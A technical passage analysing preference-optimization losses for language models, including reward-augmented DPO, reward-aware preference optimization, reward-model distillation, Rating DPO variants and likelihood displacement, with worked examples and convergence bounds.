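Its derivative is $2\sigma(d) - 1$, which is negative when $d$ is below zero and positive when $d$ is above zero. The loss is therefore lowest at $d = 0$, where the relative odds of the two responses are the same as in the reference model. Any general preference for the better response raises the loss.

| Model | $d_9$ | $d_8$ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
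| Same as the reference model | 0 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Prefers the response scored 9 at either goal | 2 | 2 | 2.254 |
| Prefers whichever response matches the goal | 2 | −2 | 0.254 |

In ordinary DPO, the preference in the second row would lower the loss. Here it leaves the loss higher than no training at all.

The same pressure applies to a model that partly follows the goal. Write $d_9 = m + s$ and $d_8 = m - s$, where $m$ is the model's average preference for the response scored 9 and $s$ is the part that depends on the goal. For any fixed $s$, the loss is lowest at $m = 0$. At that minimum, the model prefers the better response no more strongly than the reference model does, averaged over the two goals, and any preference it has learned depends on the score in the prompt.

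At the start of training, both records have a gradient weight of 0.5, and their prompts differ by a single number. Their updates cancel to the extent that the network treats the two prompts alike, leaving only the part that makes it respond differently to a 9 and an 8.

This is a strength if the aim is a model that follows the goal score, because the model has no other way to lower the loss. The trained models do respond to the score. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the goal from 10 to 6, the length-controlled win rate of their Qwen2 model fell from 31.2% to 25.6%. The drawback is that the loss never covers requests without a goal score, so it gives no direct reason to expect better answers when someone leaves the score out.

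Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping only the record with the chosen response's score. This variant never reverses a pair, so a model could learn exactly what it would from ordinary DPO, without using the goal. They found the variant sufficient when a strong reward model had ranked the responses, which suggests that reversal isn't always necessary. With a weaker reward model, they concluded that training needs both records.

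### Score gaps and ties

The relabeled rewards do contain the size of the score gap. At a goal of 9, the rejected response earns −1 if it scored 8 and −64 if it scored 1. If the KL-regularized objective used these rewards with $\beta = 1$, and two responses scored 9 and 8 were equally likely under the reference model, the optimal model would give the better one 73% of the time at a goal of 9 and 95% of the time at a goal of 10. If the scores were 9 and 1, it would almost never give the worse one at either goal.

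But the relabeling uses these numbers only to decide which response to mark as chosen, and then discards them. As in ordinary DPO, the score gap never enters the loss.

For some models, including Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It, Zhang and colleagues limited the implicit reward gap with label smoothing, which treats each label as having a 30% chance of being backwards. They used the same smoothing for the ordinary DPO baseline. With this smoothing, the loss on a record is lowest at an implicit reward gap of about 0.85, whether the responses scored 9 and 8 or 9 and 1. Smoothing doesn't affect the cancellation, because the smoothed losses on the two records still add up to $L(d)$ when the model ignores the goal.

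The size of the gap could still influence what the model learns, through the prompt. Suppose the model's preference between two responses changes linearly with the goal, at the same rate $w$ for every pair. The loss on a pair scored $a$ and $b$ is then lowest when the preference switches direction halfway between the two scores. At goal $a$, the implicit reward gap is $w(a-b)/2$, or $0.5w$ for a 9 against an 8 and $4w$ for a 9 against a 1. A model that generalized this way would separate near-ties less than clear wins, although no score gap appears in its loss. A real network may not treat numbers in a prompt so evenly, and if it treated "8" and "9" as unrelated labels, the size of the gap would be lost.

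When two responses have equal scores, both earn a reward of 0, so the relabeling has no basis for ordering them. Such pairs can occur when a dataset's builders draw the rejected response at random, as they did for Zephyr. If a tied pair stays in the dataset with an arbitrary order, its two records have the same goal score and opposite labels. The loss on them is $L(d)$ even for a model that follows the goal perfectly, and it is lowest at $d = 0$.

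For exact ties, this is the right result. Ordinary DPO would increase the odds of one response over the other without limit, while training on the relabeled pair keeps those odds close to the reference model's. But any difference in the scores removes this protection. If the scores are averages of four aspect ratings, a quarter-point difference changes the ideal gap at each goal from zero to infinity.

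### What the convergence theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a version of their method approaches the best possible policy as the dataset grows. They measure a policy $\pi$ by its average goal-conditioned reward at the top goal $g^\star$, which is 10 in practice, and call this average $J(\pi)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\left\{\frac{\sqrt6}{4}\,(1+e^B)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\right\}$$

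Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, $N$ is the number of relabeled records (twice the number of original pairs), $B$ bounds the range of the rewards, $C$ measures how well the data cover the top goal, and $\iota$ grows with the complexity of the set of reward functions considered. The bound on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Zhang and colleagues point out that their theory guarantees convergence to the global optimum, whereas earlier theory on goal-conditioned supervised learning typically guaranteed only local improvement.

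The theorem covers a different training objective from the one in their experiments. It adds a supervised term to the DPO loss:

$$-\eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_0\sim\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(\cdot\mid x,g^\star)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x,g^\star)\big]$$

This term rewards the model for imitating a supervised policy $\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}$ at the top goal. Zhang and colleagues suggest fitting that policy to all the chosen responses in the original dataset, each paired with the top goal whatever its score. The practical method has no such term. The supervised term pushes the model directly toward chosen responses at the goal used in deployment, because no reversed record offsets it. It also treats a chosen response scored 2 as a 10, which brings back some of the indiscriminate learning that the relabeling removes.

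The proof also assumes that the set of reward functions under consideration includes the true goal-conditioned reward, and that raters choose between responses randomly, with probabilities given by a Bradley-Terry model using that reward. The relabeled data don't have this randomness, because the response that matches the goal always wins.

The bound on rewards also makes the guarantee very loose. On a scale from 1 to 10, the squared-error reward runs from −81 to 0, so $B$ is 81 and the factor $(1+e^B)^2$ is about $10^{70}$. Dividing by the square root of the number of records, here 100,000, barely changes that. With rewards in a range of width 1, the factor would be about 14, but the raters' choices would then have to be much noisier. The theorem therefore supports the rate of improvement with more data, but it doesn't give a useful error estimate for a dataset like UltraFeedback.

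The coverage condition matters most for the request for a 10. $C$ compares how wrong a reward function can be at the top goal with how wrong it is on the training data. If $C$ is finite, a reward function that fits the training data well can't be badly wrong at a goal of 10. Zhang and colleagues show that $C$ is at most a density ratio whose denominator is the frequency of top-goal records. If the data contain no such records, this bound is infinite, but $C$ can still be finite if the reward functions are simple enough that an error at 10 would also produce errors at 8 and 9. The theorem therefore assumes that the data contain information about a goal of 10, either directly or through records at lower goals, so it isn't evidence that the model will extrapolate.

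### Earlier methods that condition on results

The idea of training a model on outcomes and then requesting a good one is older than DPO. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied it to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behavior. The method labels each step with its return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. A transformer then learns to predict the action from the return-to-go, the current state and the recent history. At test time, the user sets a target return, and the program subtracts each reward from the target as the agent earns it.

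In one of their examples, they trained a model to find the shortest path through a graph using only random walks, with a penalty of one point for every step taken before reaching the destination. When they conditioned the model on the highest possible return at each node, it produced optimal paths without any expert demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues hope for the same kind of improvement beyond the training data when they set a goal of 10.

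Decision Transformer learns purely by imitation. If an action led to a return of 50, training makes that action more likely at a target of 50, but doesn't compare it with a worse action at the same target. Reward-augmented DPO compares two responses under the same target and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.

Conditioning on returns can help a lot when the data vary in quality. On records from an agent still learning to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Decision Transformer scored 82.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100. Imitation without returns scored 27.6. But Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the best part of the data, which sometimes worked better. On medium-quality data for a walking robot, imitating the top 25% scored 80.9 and Decision Transformer 74.0. They note that finding the best cutoff requires trials in the environment,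 which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Builders with scored preference data could likewise discard pairs with poor winners instead of writing the scores into prompts.

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal result of such training as a family of policies, one for each target return. SteerLM, a 2023 method for language models, had a similar goal. As *HelpSteer* (2023) explains, one model predicts scores for several attributes of each response. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the language model to generate the response from the request and those scores. After training, a user can set each attribute separately, for instance to get more humor.

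SteerLM trains the model on responses labeled with their scores but has no rejected responses, so the model is never taught that a response scoring 2 is wrong when the prompt asks for a 4. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original method doesn't explicitly enforce a match between the output and the requested attributes. The paper's revised method, SteerLM 2.0, samples several responses from the trained model and moves the model toward the distribution that a reward model implies for those attributes. Reward-augmented DPO addresses the same weakness without new samples, because each record already includes a response that doesn't match the requested score.

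Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had no scores, so in *OpenChat* they conditioned the model on the source of each response. They used about 70,000 user-shared conversations, around 6,000 with GPT-4 and the rest with GPT-3.5. They gave each group its own conversation template, assigned a reward of 1 to the GPT-4 group and a smaller fixed reward to the GPT-3.5 group, and weighted an imitation loss by the exponential of the reward. At inference, the model always receives the GPT-4 template.

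OpenChat's label records which model wrote a response, so a poor GPT-4 answer gets the same label as an excellent one. The rewards can't correct this because every response with the same label also has the same reward. They change how much each group counts in training, but not which responses the model should prefer within a group. A goal score can distinguish the excellent answer from the poor one if the judge has scored both accurately.

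Directional Preference Alignment (2024) conditions the model on a mix of qualities. Zhang and colleagues classify it as a variant of rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the best of several sampled responses. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) describes the method as letting users specify trade-offs in a reward space with several axes. The axes in the original experiments were helpfulness and verbosity. A user can give helpfulness more weight relative to verbosity, but the prompt sets only the direction of improvement, whereas a goal score can request a specific level, such as an 8 or a 10.

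### Recent work on conditional preference training

Most recent methods in this area condition on something other than an achieved score. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) writes weights into the prompt in plain language, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful, and trains the model on the corresponding weighted reward. This method is closer to Directional Preference Alignment than to reward-augmented data. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) conditions on how sensitive to risk the model should be. It also reviews methods that build such settings into the model's parameters instead of describing them in the prompt. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses SteerLM's format as a baseline, comparing its own model with one trained on prompts that begin with a list of attributes and their levels.

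*Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) describes the method most similar to reward-augmented data. It also uses each pair in both orders and trains with DPO, but it conditions on a short written description of the desired result. A stronger model writes a response to fit each description. For one rubric about unconventional writing, a high target score becomes an instruction to write fragmented, illogical text, and a low one becomes an instruction to write clearly and conventionally. Each response is chosen under its own instruction and rejected under the other.

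Gallego trained five models on 900 such examples and had a judge model score their outputs from 0 to 100. After training, all five models produced outputs in the requested band (low, moderate or extremely high) more often. Mistral-Nemo-12B improved the most in rank correlation between target and score, from 0.74 to 0.93, and its accuracy rose from 60% to 83%. Phi-4-14B could already order its outputs by target score, with a correlation of 0.92 before training and 0.93 after, so training mainly improved its accuracy, from 68% to 77%.

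These results support the claim that reversed pairs can teach a model to follow a condition in its prompt, but they are weaker evidence for numerical goal scores. A written instruction describes what to do, which is why the untrained models were right more than half the time, but the number 8 means little to a model before training. The targets also described style, and matching a requested style doesn't show that a model's answers have improved.

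By contrast, *RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) never reverses the preference labels. It puts the same rubric, a list of qualities to prefer and avoid, into the prompt for both responses. Every pair includes the rubric during the first tenth of training. The share of pairs with the rubric then declines, reaching zero for the last tenth. A model that ignores the rubric can still learn from the pairs as in ordinary DPO, so it doesn't need the rubric after training.

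This avoids dependence on a special prompt, but the benefits varied by model. After training on the Tulu 3 preference data, Qwen3-4B averaged 50.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% after ordinary DPO. Mistral-7B averaged 45.3% with either method, and its score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, was eight points lower than with ordinary DPO.

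## The case for fitting the gap between scores

Reward-augmented data uses the score gap only to decide which response in a pair to mark as chosen. Several other methods put the gap into the loss, so that a 9 against a 1 trains the model differently from a 9 against an 8. If $s(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, their losses compare these two quantities:

$$d = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l), \qquad \Delta = s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)$$

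Here $d$ is the implicit reward gap, which changes as the model trains, and $\Delta$ is the score gap, which stays fixed. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$ and doesn't contain $\Delta$.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(d)$ is the trained model's estimate of the probability that a rater prefers the chosen response. In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out that DPO treats the true probability as 1 for every pair, and that $\sigma(d)$ reaches 1 only when $d$ is infinite. If raters would only slightly prefer the chosen response, the true probability is well below 1. The score gap can be used to estimate this probability.

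### Reward-aware preference optimization

NVIDIA ran into this problem while training its Nemotron-4 340B model. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), DPO made both the chosen and the rejected responses less likely, even when the chosen ones were good. Long training also caused overfitting, and a gain on one benchmark, such as MT-Bench, usually came with a loss on another, such as the knowledge test MMLU. NVIDIA added a loss term that trained the model to imitate the chosen responses, and used a reward model to remove pairs whose chosen response was poor.

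They also blamed the missing scores, because DPO tried to widen the gap as much as possible even when the rejected response was only slightly worse. Their solution, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), trains $d$ to match the score gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = \sigma(\eta\Delta)\log\frac{\sigma(\eta\Delta)}{\sigma(d)} + \big(1-\sigma(\eta\Delta)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(\eta\Delta)}{1-\sigma(d)}$$

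The constant $\eta$ converts points on the judge's scale into units of implicit reward. The formula is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, or weighted coin flips. One coin comes up heads with probability $\sigma(\eta\Delta)$, the preference probability that the scores imply, and the other with probability $\sigma(d)$, the model's estimate. The divergence is called the backward Bernoulli KL because it averages using the probabilities implied by the scores instead of the model's.

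The loss is zero when $d = \eta\Delta$, and its derivative with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - \sigma(\eta\Delta)$. With $\eta = 1$, the target probability is 0.73 for a 9 against an 8 and 0.9997 for a 9 against a 1. Training starts at $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so the initial push to widen the gap is 0.23 for the near-tie and almost 0.5 for the clear win, compared with 0.5 for both under DPO. RPO therefore behaves much like DPO on the clear win until $d$ gets close to 8. On the near-tie, it pushes less than half as hard and reverses direction if $d$ goes above 1.

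How much RPO differs from DPO depends on $\eta$. At $\eta = 0.1$, the target is 0.52 for the near-tie and 0.69 for the clear win, so even the clear win moves the model only a little. At $\eta = 5$, even the near-tie has a target of 0.993, so RPO is almost the same as DPO. NVIDIA fixed $\eta$ at 1 and tuned $\beta$ between 0.001 and 1.

Kim and colleagues use the same target probability, $\sigma(\gamma\Delta)$, in a cross-entropy loss. This loss differs from RPO's only by the entropy of the target, which doesn't depend on the model, so the two losses have the same gradient.

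NVIDIA applied RPO after DPO, using the DPO-trained model as both the starting point and the reference model. It ran three rounds, each using the previous round's model for both. The engineers relaxed the filter on chosen responses, which increased the dataset from 160,000 to 300,000 pairs. Viano and colleagues conclude that poor chosen responses do little harm when the loss includes the score gap. But NVIDIA changed the filter, the amount of data and the loss together, so we can't separate their effects. And because RPO uses only the gap, it still trains the model to favor a poor chosen response over the rejected one, though only up to a limit.

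### DPO, IPO and REINFORCE as special cases

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2025) generalizes the loss to $\mathbb{D}[\,d \,\|\, \eta\Delta\,]$, where $\mathbb{D}$ is any measure of distance between the two gaps. The target and the penalty for missing it can then be chosen separately, and many existing methods are combinations of a particular target and penalty.

DPO is RPO with an infinite target for every pair. As $\eta\Delta$ grows, $\sigma(\eta\Delta)$ approaches 1, the second term of the RPO loss vanishes, and the first becomes $-\log\sigma(d)$, the DPO loss. DPO with label smoothing uses the same distance but gives every pair the same finite target, such as 0.85 for a 30% chance of a wrong label.

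IPO uses a squared distance. Its loss is usually written with the log ratios before multiplication by $\beta$:

$$\left(\frac{d}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\left(d - \frac12\right)^2$$

The target for $d$ is therefore always ½.

The framework also covers a reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE samples responses from the model in training and makes each one more likely in proportion to its reward. The leave-one-out version (RLOO) first subtracts the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt, so a response gains probability only if it is better than that average. To derive it, Sun and colleagues extend the squared distance from two responses to $K$:

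$$\mathcal{L} = \frac12\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(u_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}u_j\Big)^2, \qquad u_k = \hat r_\theta(x,y_k) - \eta\, s(x,y_k)$$

With $\eta = 1$, $-u_k$ is the score of response $k$ minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. A gradient step raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to how far its $-u_k$ exceeds the average for the other responses. If the responses are fresh samples from the model, this is the RLOO update, up to a constant factor.

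For example, take four samples scored 9, 8, 1 and 1 at the start of training, when all the implicit rewards are 0. The response scored 8 exceeds the average of the others by 4.33, so it gains probability, though less than the response scored 9, which exceeds the average of the others by 5.67. If the response scored 8 were paired only with the one scored 9, it would be the rejected response. RPO's KL distance also extends to groups of responses, but it gives the response scored 8 a push of only 0.02, compared with 0.48 for the response scored 9, because 8 is just above the point at which a response should gain probability.

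The squared loss for a group can also be written as a constant times the sum of $(u_i - u_j)^2$ over all its pairs, so RLOO amounts to fitting the score gap for every pair of fresh samples. Every pair counts equally in this sum, so the derivation by Sun and colleagues seems right. Gaikwad (2025) argues in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* that RLOO cannot be reduced to a pairwise loss, because the weight of a pair depends on the other responses in the batch. That is true of GRPO, a related algorithm that divides rewards by their spread within the group, but not of RLOO.

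### Distilling a reward model

Using the squared distance with the real score gap as the target gives the distillation loss of Fisch and colleagues:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta - d)^2\big]$$

Distillation usually means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Here, the language model is trained so that the differences between its implicit rewards match the differences between a reward model's scores. Fisch and colleagues first train the reward model on the preference data, then use it to score each response once before training the language model. The reward model isn't needed after that, so it can be much larger than the language model.

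The distillation loss doesn't need preference labels either. Swapping the two responses reverses the signs of both $\Delta$ and $d$, which leaves the square unchanged. Developers can therefore train on any two responses that the reward model can score, including pairs that no rater has compared.

With scores of 9 and 8, the distillation loss is lowest at $d = 1$, and with scores of 9 and 1 it is lowest at $d = 8$. RPO has the same targets at $\eta = 1$, but the two losses penalize misses differently. The push under distillation is $2(\Delta - d)$, so at $d = 0$ it is 2 for the near-tie and 16 for the clear win. When a network can't fit every gap exactly, distillation therefore favors the widest ones. It is also more sensitive than RPO to errors in those gaps. If the judge's scores put a gap at 9 instead of 8, distillation's target moves by 1, while RPO's target probability only rises from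 0.9997 to 0.9999.

A finite target can still be extreme. At $\beta = 0.1$, fitting a score gap of 8 requires the log-probability of the higher-scoring response to rise by 80 relative to the other's, which multiplies the odds between them by about $5\times10^{34}$.

### Rating DPO and its variants

Viano and colleagues keep the preference labels and use the scores as a second source of information. Their first method, Rating DPO (RDPO), adds the score to the unknown reward behind the labels, $r(x,y)$, in the KL-regularized objective:

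$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,s(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

A smaller $\beta_1$ means more trust in the scores. The rest of the derivation follows DPO's. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta + s/\beta_1)$, and solving for $r$ gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,s(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

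Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model cancels $Z(x)$ as before and produces the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(d - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta\right)$$

RDPO adds the score gap to the gap the labels imply, so it does not train $d$ to match the score gap alone. If many raters compared a response scored 9 with one scored 8 and split 73 to 27 in favor of the first, and $\beta_1 = \beta$, the loss would be lowest at $d = 2$, with one point from the labels and one from the scores. When the pair has only one label, as it usually does, the loss keeps falling as $d$ grows, as it does for DPO. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that a log-sigmoid loss doesn't penalize a gap for being too wide.

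The score gap does change the size of the push, which is $\sigma(\Delta - d)$ when $\beta_1 = \beta$. It starts at 0.73 for the near-tie and 0.9997 for the clear win. Both are higher than DPO's 0.5, whereas RPO lowers the push for the near-tie. Once $d$ reaches 2, RDPO's push is 0.27 for the near-tie and still 0.998 for the clear win, compared with 0.12 for either pair under DPO. RDPO therefore distinguishes the pairs by training harder and longer on clear wins. It doesn't protect a good response that narrowly lost, although doing so was one of NVIDIA's aims for RPO.

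Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) had already proposed a loss of this form in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. They subtract an offset, $\alpha f(\Delta)$, from $d$, where $f$ is any increasing function. They derive the loss from the probability that the chosen response's reward, with random noise added, exceeds the rejected one's by more than the offset. RDPO is the case where the offset is proportional to the score gap, so Viano and colleagues' contribution is a different derivation and a guarantee about the result.

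Their second method, Rating IPO (RIPO), replaces the log-sigmoid with a square:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RIPO}} = \left(d - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta - \frac12\right)^2$$

This has a finite target even with a single label. When $\beta_1 = \beta$, the targets are 1.5 for the near-tie and 8.5 for the clear win, both half a point higher than in distillation.

The third method, ML-RDPO (maximum-likelihood RDPO), treats the label and the score gap as two separate measurements of the same reward difference. Suppose that the score gap equals the true difference plus normally distributed noise with variance $V$, and that, for a given pair of responses, this noise has no connection with the rater's choice. The log-likelihood of seeing both measurements is then a sum, and reversing its sign gives the loss

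$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ML\text{-}RDPO}} = -\log\sigma(d) + \frac{(\Delta - d)^2}{2V}$$

The first term is the DPO loss and the second is the distillation loss, weighted by how precise the scores are. Since the terms are separate, a developer can drop the second for any pair without scores. RDPO needs a score gap for every pair, so the developer has to estimate any missing gaps first.

The squared term gives ML-RDPO a finite optimum. At $V = 1$, the optimum is 1.23 for the near-tie and 8.0003 for the clear win. Viano and colleagues used $V = 1/100$ in their experiments. If the scores are on a scale from 1 to 10, this setting gives an optimum of 1.003 for the near-tie, so the method is almost pure distillation.

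The assumption that the label and the score noise are unrelated doesn't hold for UltraFeedback, where the label comes directly from the scores. A judge that overrates a response by three points may get both the score gap and the label wrong, and ML-RDPO counts this one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

The table compares these losses for a pair with one label. The push is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to $d$ at the start of training. Learning rates can compensate for the overall size of the pushes, so comparing the two pairs under the same loss is more useful.

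| Loss | Best $d$, 9 against 8 | Best $d$, 9 against 1 | Initial push, 9 against 8 | Initial push, 9 against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No finite value | No finite value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RPO ($\eta = 1$) | 1 | 8 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Distillation | 1 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| RDPO ($\beta_1 = \beta$) | No finite value | No finite value | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| RIPO ($\beta_1 = \beta$) | 1.5 | 8.5 | 3 | 17 |
| ML-RDPO ($V = 1$) | 1.23 | 8.00 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

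The clear win gets eight times the push of the near-tie under distillation, about twice under RPO and only 1.4 times under RDPO.

All of these methods apply one gap to a whole response. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead varies $\beta$ from token to token, using the implicit rewards of a model already trained with DPO. If that model favored a token in the rejected response, the new training pushes down that token's probability less than that of the other tokens.

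### Two guarantees from Viano and colleagues

Viano and colleagues also prove that the score gap can reduce the amount of data needed. They measure the quality of the scores by the average squared error of the score gaps, over pairs $y, y'$ drawn from the distribution that produced the training responses:

$$\mathrm{Err}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big((r(x,y)-r(x,y')) - (s(x,y)-s(x,y'))\big)^2\Big]$$

Only errors in the gaps count here, not a constant bias in the scores. The corresponding quantity for learning from $N$ labels alone is

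$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \frac{c\,R_{\max}^2\,e^{4R_{\max}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward (the lowest is at least 0), $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and $c$ is a constant. With the right choice of $\beta_1$, the policy that RDPO learns falls short of the best one by at most

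$$O\left(\sqrt{C_{\max}\cdot\min\{\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{DPO}},\ \mathrm{Err}(s)\}}\right)$$

The error therefore depends on the better of the two sources of information. Accurate scores speed up learning, and the error bound is no worse than DPO's even when the scores are inaccurate.

The right $\beta_1$ is $\beta\cdot\mathrm{Err}(s)/\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true rewards. Viano and colleagues tried five values on one model and used the best one for two others. The protection against inaccurate scores also requires labels that don't come from those scores. The proof assumes that raters choose according to the true reward, so DPO's bound no longer holds as a fallback when the labels come from the same scores.

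The second theorem covers ML-RDPO. If the noise in the scores is normally distributed with variance $V$, the shortfall is at most

$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{C_{\max}\,\min\{e^{R_{\max}}R_{\max}^2,\ R_{\max}^2 + V\}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

The first option in the minimum grows exponentially with the reward range, like the bounds for all known methods that use only rankings. The second grows with the square of that range. With rewards from 0 to 10 and $V = 1$, the first is about 2.2 million and the second is 101. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the second option therefore requires about 22,000 times fewer pairs for the same error.

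The exponential appears because labels carry little information about large reward differences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters prefer the worse response about once in 3,000 comparisons when the rewards differ by 8, and once in 22,000 when they differ by 10. Thousands of labels on the same pair might not distinguish the two cases, but a single score gap with a variance of 1 gives a reasonable estimate of the difference.

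Most of this advantage comes from the squared term. Viano and colleagues note that the same proof gives distillation alone a bound with $R_{\max}^2 + V$, so the labels help only when the scores are very noisy. The theorem also assumes the errors average to zero for each pair of responses. A judge that consistently overrates long answers violates this assumption, and collecting more of its scores won't correct the bias.

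Both bounds also include $C_{\max}$, which depends on how well the training data cover the responses that a policy might produce. It is enormous if any policy under consideration can concentrate its probability on responses that almost never appear in the data. The theorems therefore guarantee little when likelihood displacement does the most damage. Viano and colleagues can replace $C_{\max}$ with the coverage of the optimal policy alone by adding another penalty for moving away from the reference model, but they found that this could make training numerically unstable.

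### When both responses become less likely

Every loss in the table depends on the model only through $d$. If the chosen and rejected responses both become a thousand times less likely, $d$ doesn't change, and neither does the loss:

$$\beta\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - k\right) - \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - k\right)\right] = d \quad\text{for any } k$$

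The main objection to fitting score gaps is that, for a single pair, no loss on differences can by itself stop the chosen response from becoming less likely. Guo, Li and Chen call this problem likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025). Supervised fine-tuning leaves both responses far more likely than meaningless text, but further training tends to erode this advantage as the model forgets. Once $d$ is large enough, the loss does nothing to restore it.

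Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation has a finite optimum for a single pair, but the result takes the chosen response's probability as given:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_l) = \log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \frac{\Delta}{\beta} + \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}$$

This is one equation with two unknowns, so it still fixes only the ratio between the two probabilities.

A finite target still limits the damage from near-ties, but it does much less for clear wins. If the chosen response scores 9 and the rejected one scores 1, the log-probabilities must move apart by 80 at $\beta = 0.1$. In the DPO run that trained GPT-2 on 100 pairs, the average log-probability gap had widened by only about 42 after 100 epochs, so a loss with this target would still have been widening it. *Nemotron-4* also kept a small loss term for imitating the chosen responses during RPO, alongside the score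 gap.

MaPPO, a method from Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, avoids the problem in part because its loss isn't purely a difference. With scores between 0 and 1, it multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by the score gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MaPPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \Delta\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Unless $\Delta$ is 1, an equal fall in both log-probabilities now raises the loss. Lan and colleagues give an example with two correct answers to an arithmetic question, scored 0.95 and 0.91. DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen answer from −14.3 to −121.5, while MaPPO raised it to −10.4. But under MaPPO the log-probability of the rejected answer still fell from −43.4 to −321.1, although that answer was also correct and its implicit reward had a weight of only 0.04.

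### Training on more pairs

Fisch and colleagues' answer to the objection is to train on many different pairs. A common shift is possible for two responses, but not for all of them, because their probabilities must sum to one. If the model matches every reward difference for a prompt, then

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = K(x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{s(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

for some constant $K(x)$ that is the same for every response. Summing over all responses shows that $K(x)$ must be $1/Z(x)$, which makes the model the optimal solution of the KL-regularized objective. The threshold that a single pair can't reveal follows from the requirement that the probabilities sum to one.

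The earlier example had ten equally likely responses, with one scored 9, one scored 8 and eight scored 1. The pair comparing the 9 with the 8 fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of those two responses. Adding eight pairs that compare the 9 with each of the poor responses fixes all the other ratios too. At $\beta = 1$, the only model that fits these nine pairs gives the two best responses 73% and 27% of the time and the rest almost never. Nine of the 45 possible pairs are enough because the reward differences are exact, so the remaining differences follow by subtraction. With the same nine pairs, DPO would push the ratio in every pair toward infinity.

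A language model has far more than ten possible responses, and any response that the pairs don't connect to the others can gain probability without changing the loss. Distillation makes it easier to add pairs because they need no preference labels and scoring a response is much faster than generating one, but it still requires generating the responses. Guo and colleagues estimate that generation is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training, and warn that a limited sample of extra responses may not remove the underdetermination.

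Guo and colleagues propose another way to cover the missing responses. They show that the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, splits into two parts. One part raises or lowers each response's probability according to how often raters prefer it to others. The other is a regularizer that needs no labels and is lowest when the model matches the reference model. In practice, DPO computes both parts only on the labeled pairs, and Guo and colleagues attribute the underdetermination to computing the regularizer this way.

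When the regularizer covers every response, any optimal model must multiply the reference probability of each unlabeled response by the same constant. It multiplies the probabilities of preferred responses by more than this constant and those of dispreferred responses by less. Probability can then no longer move from a preferred response to a few unlabeled ones. To make the calculation feasible, Guo and colleagues group all the unlabeled responses into a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total for the labeled responses.

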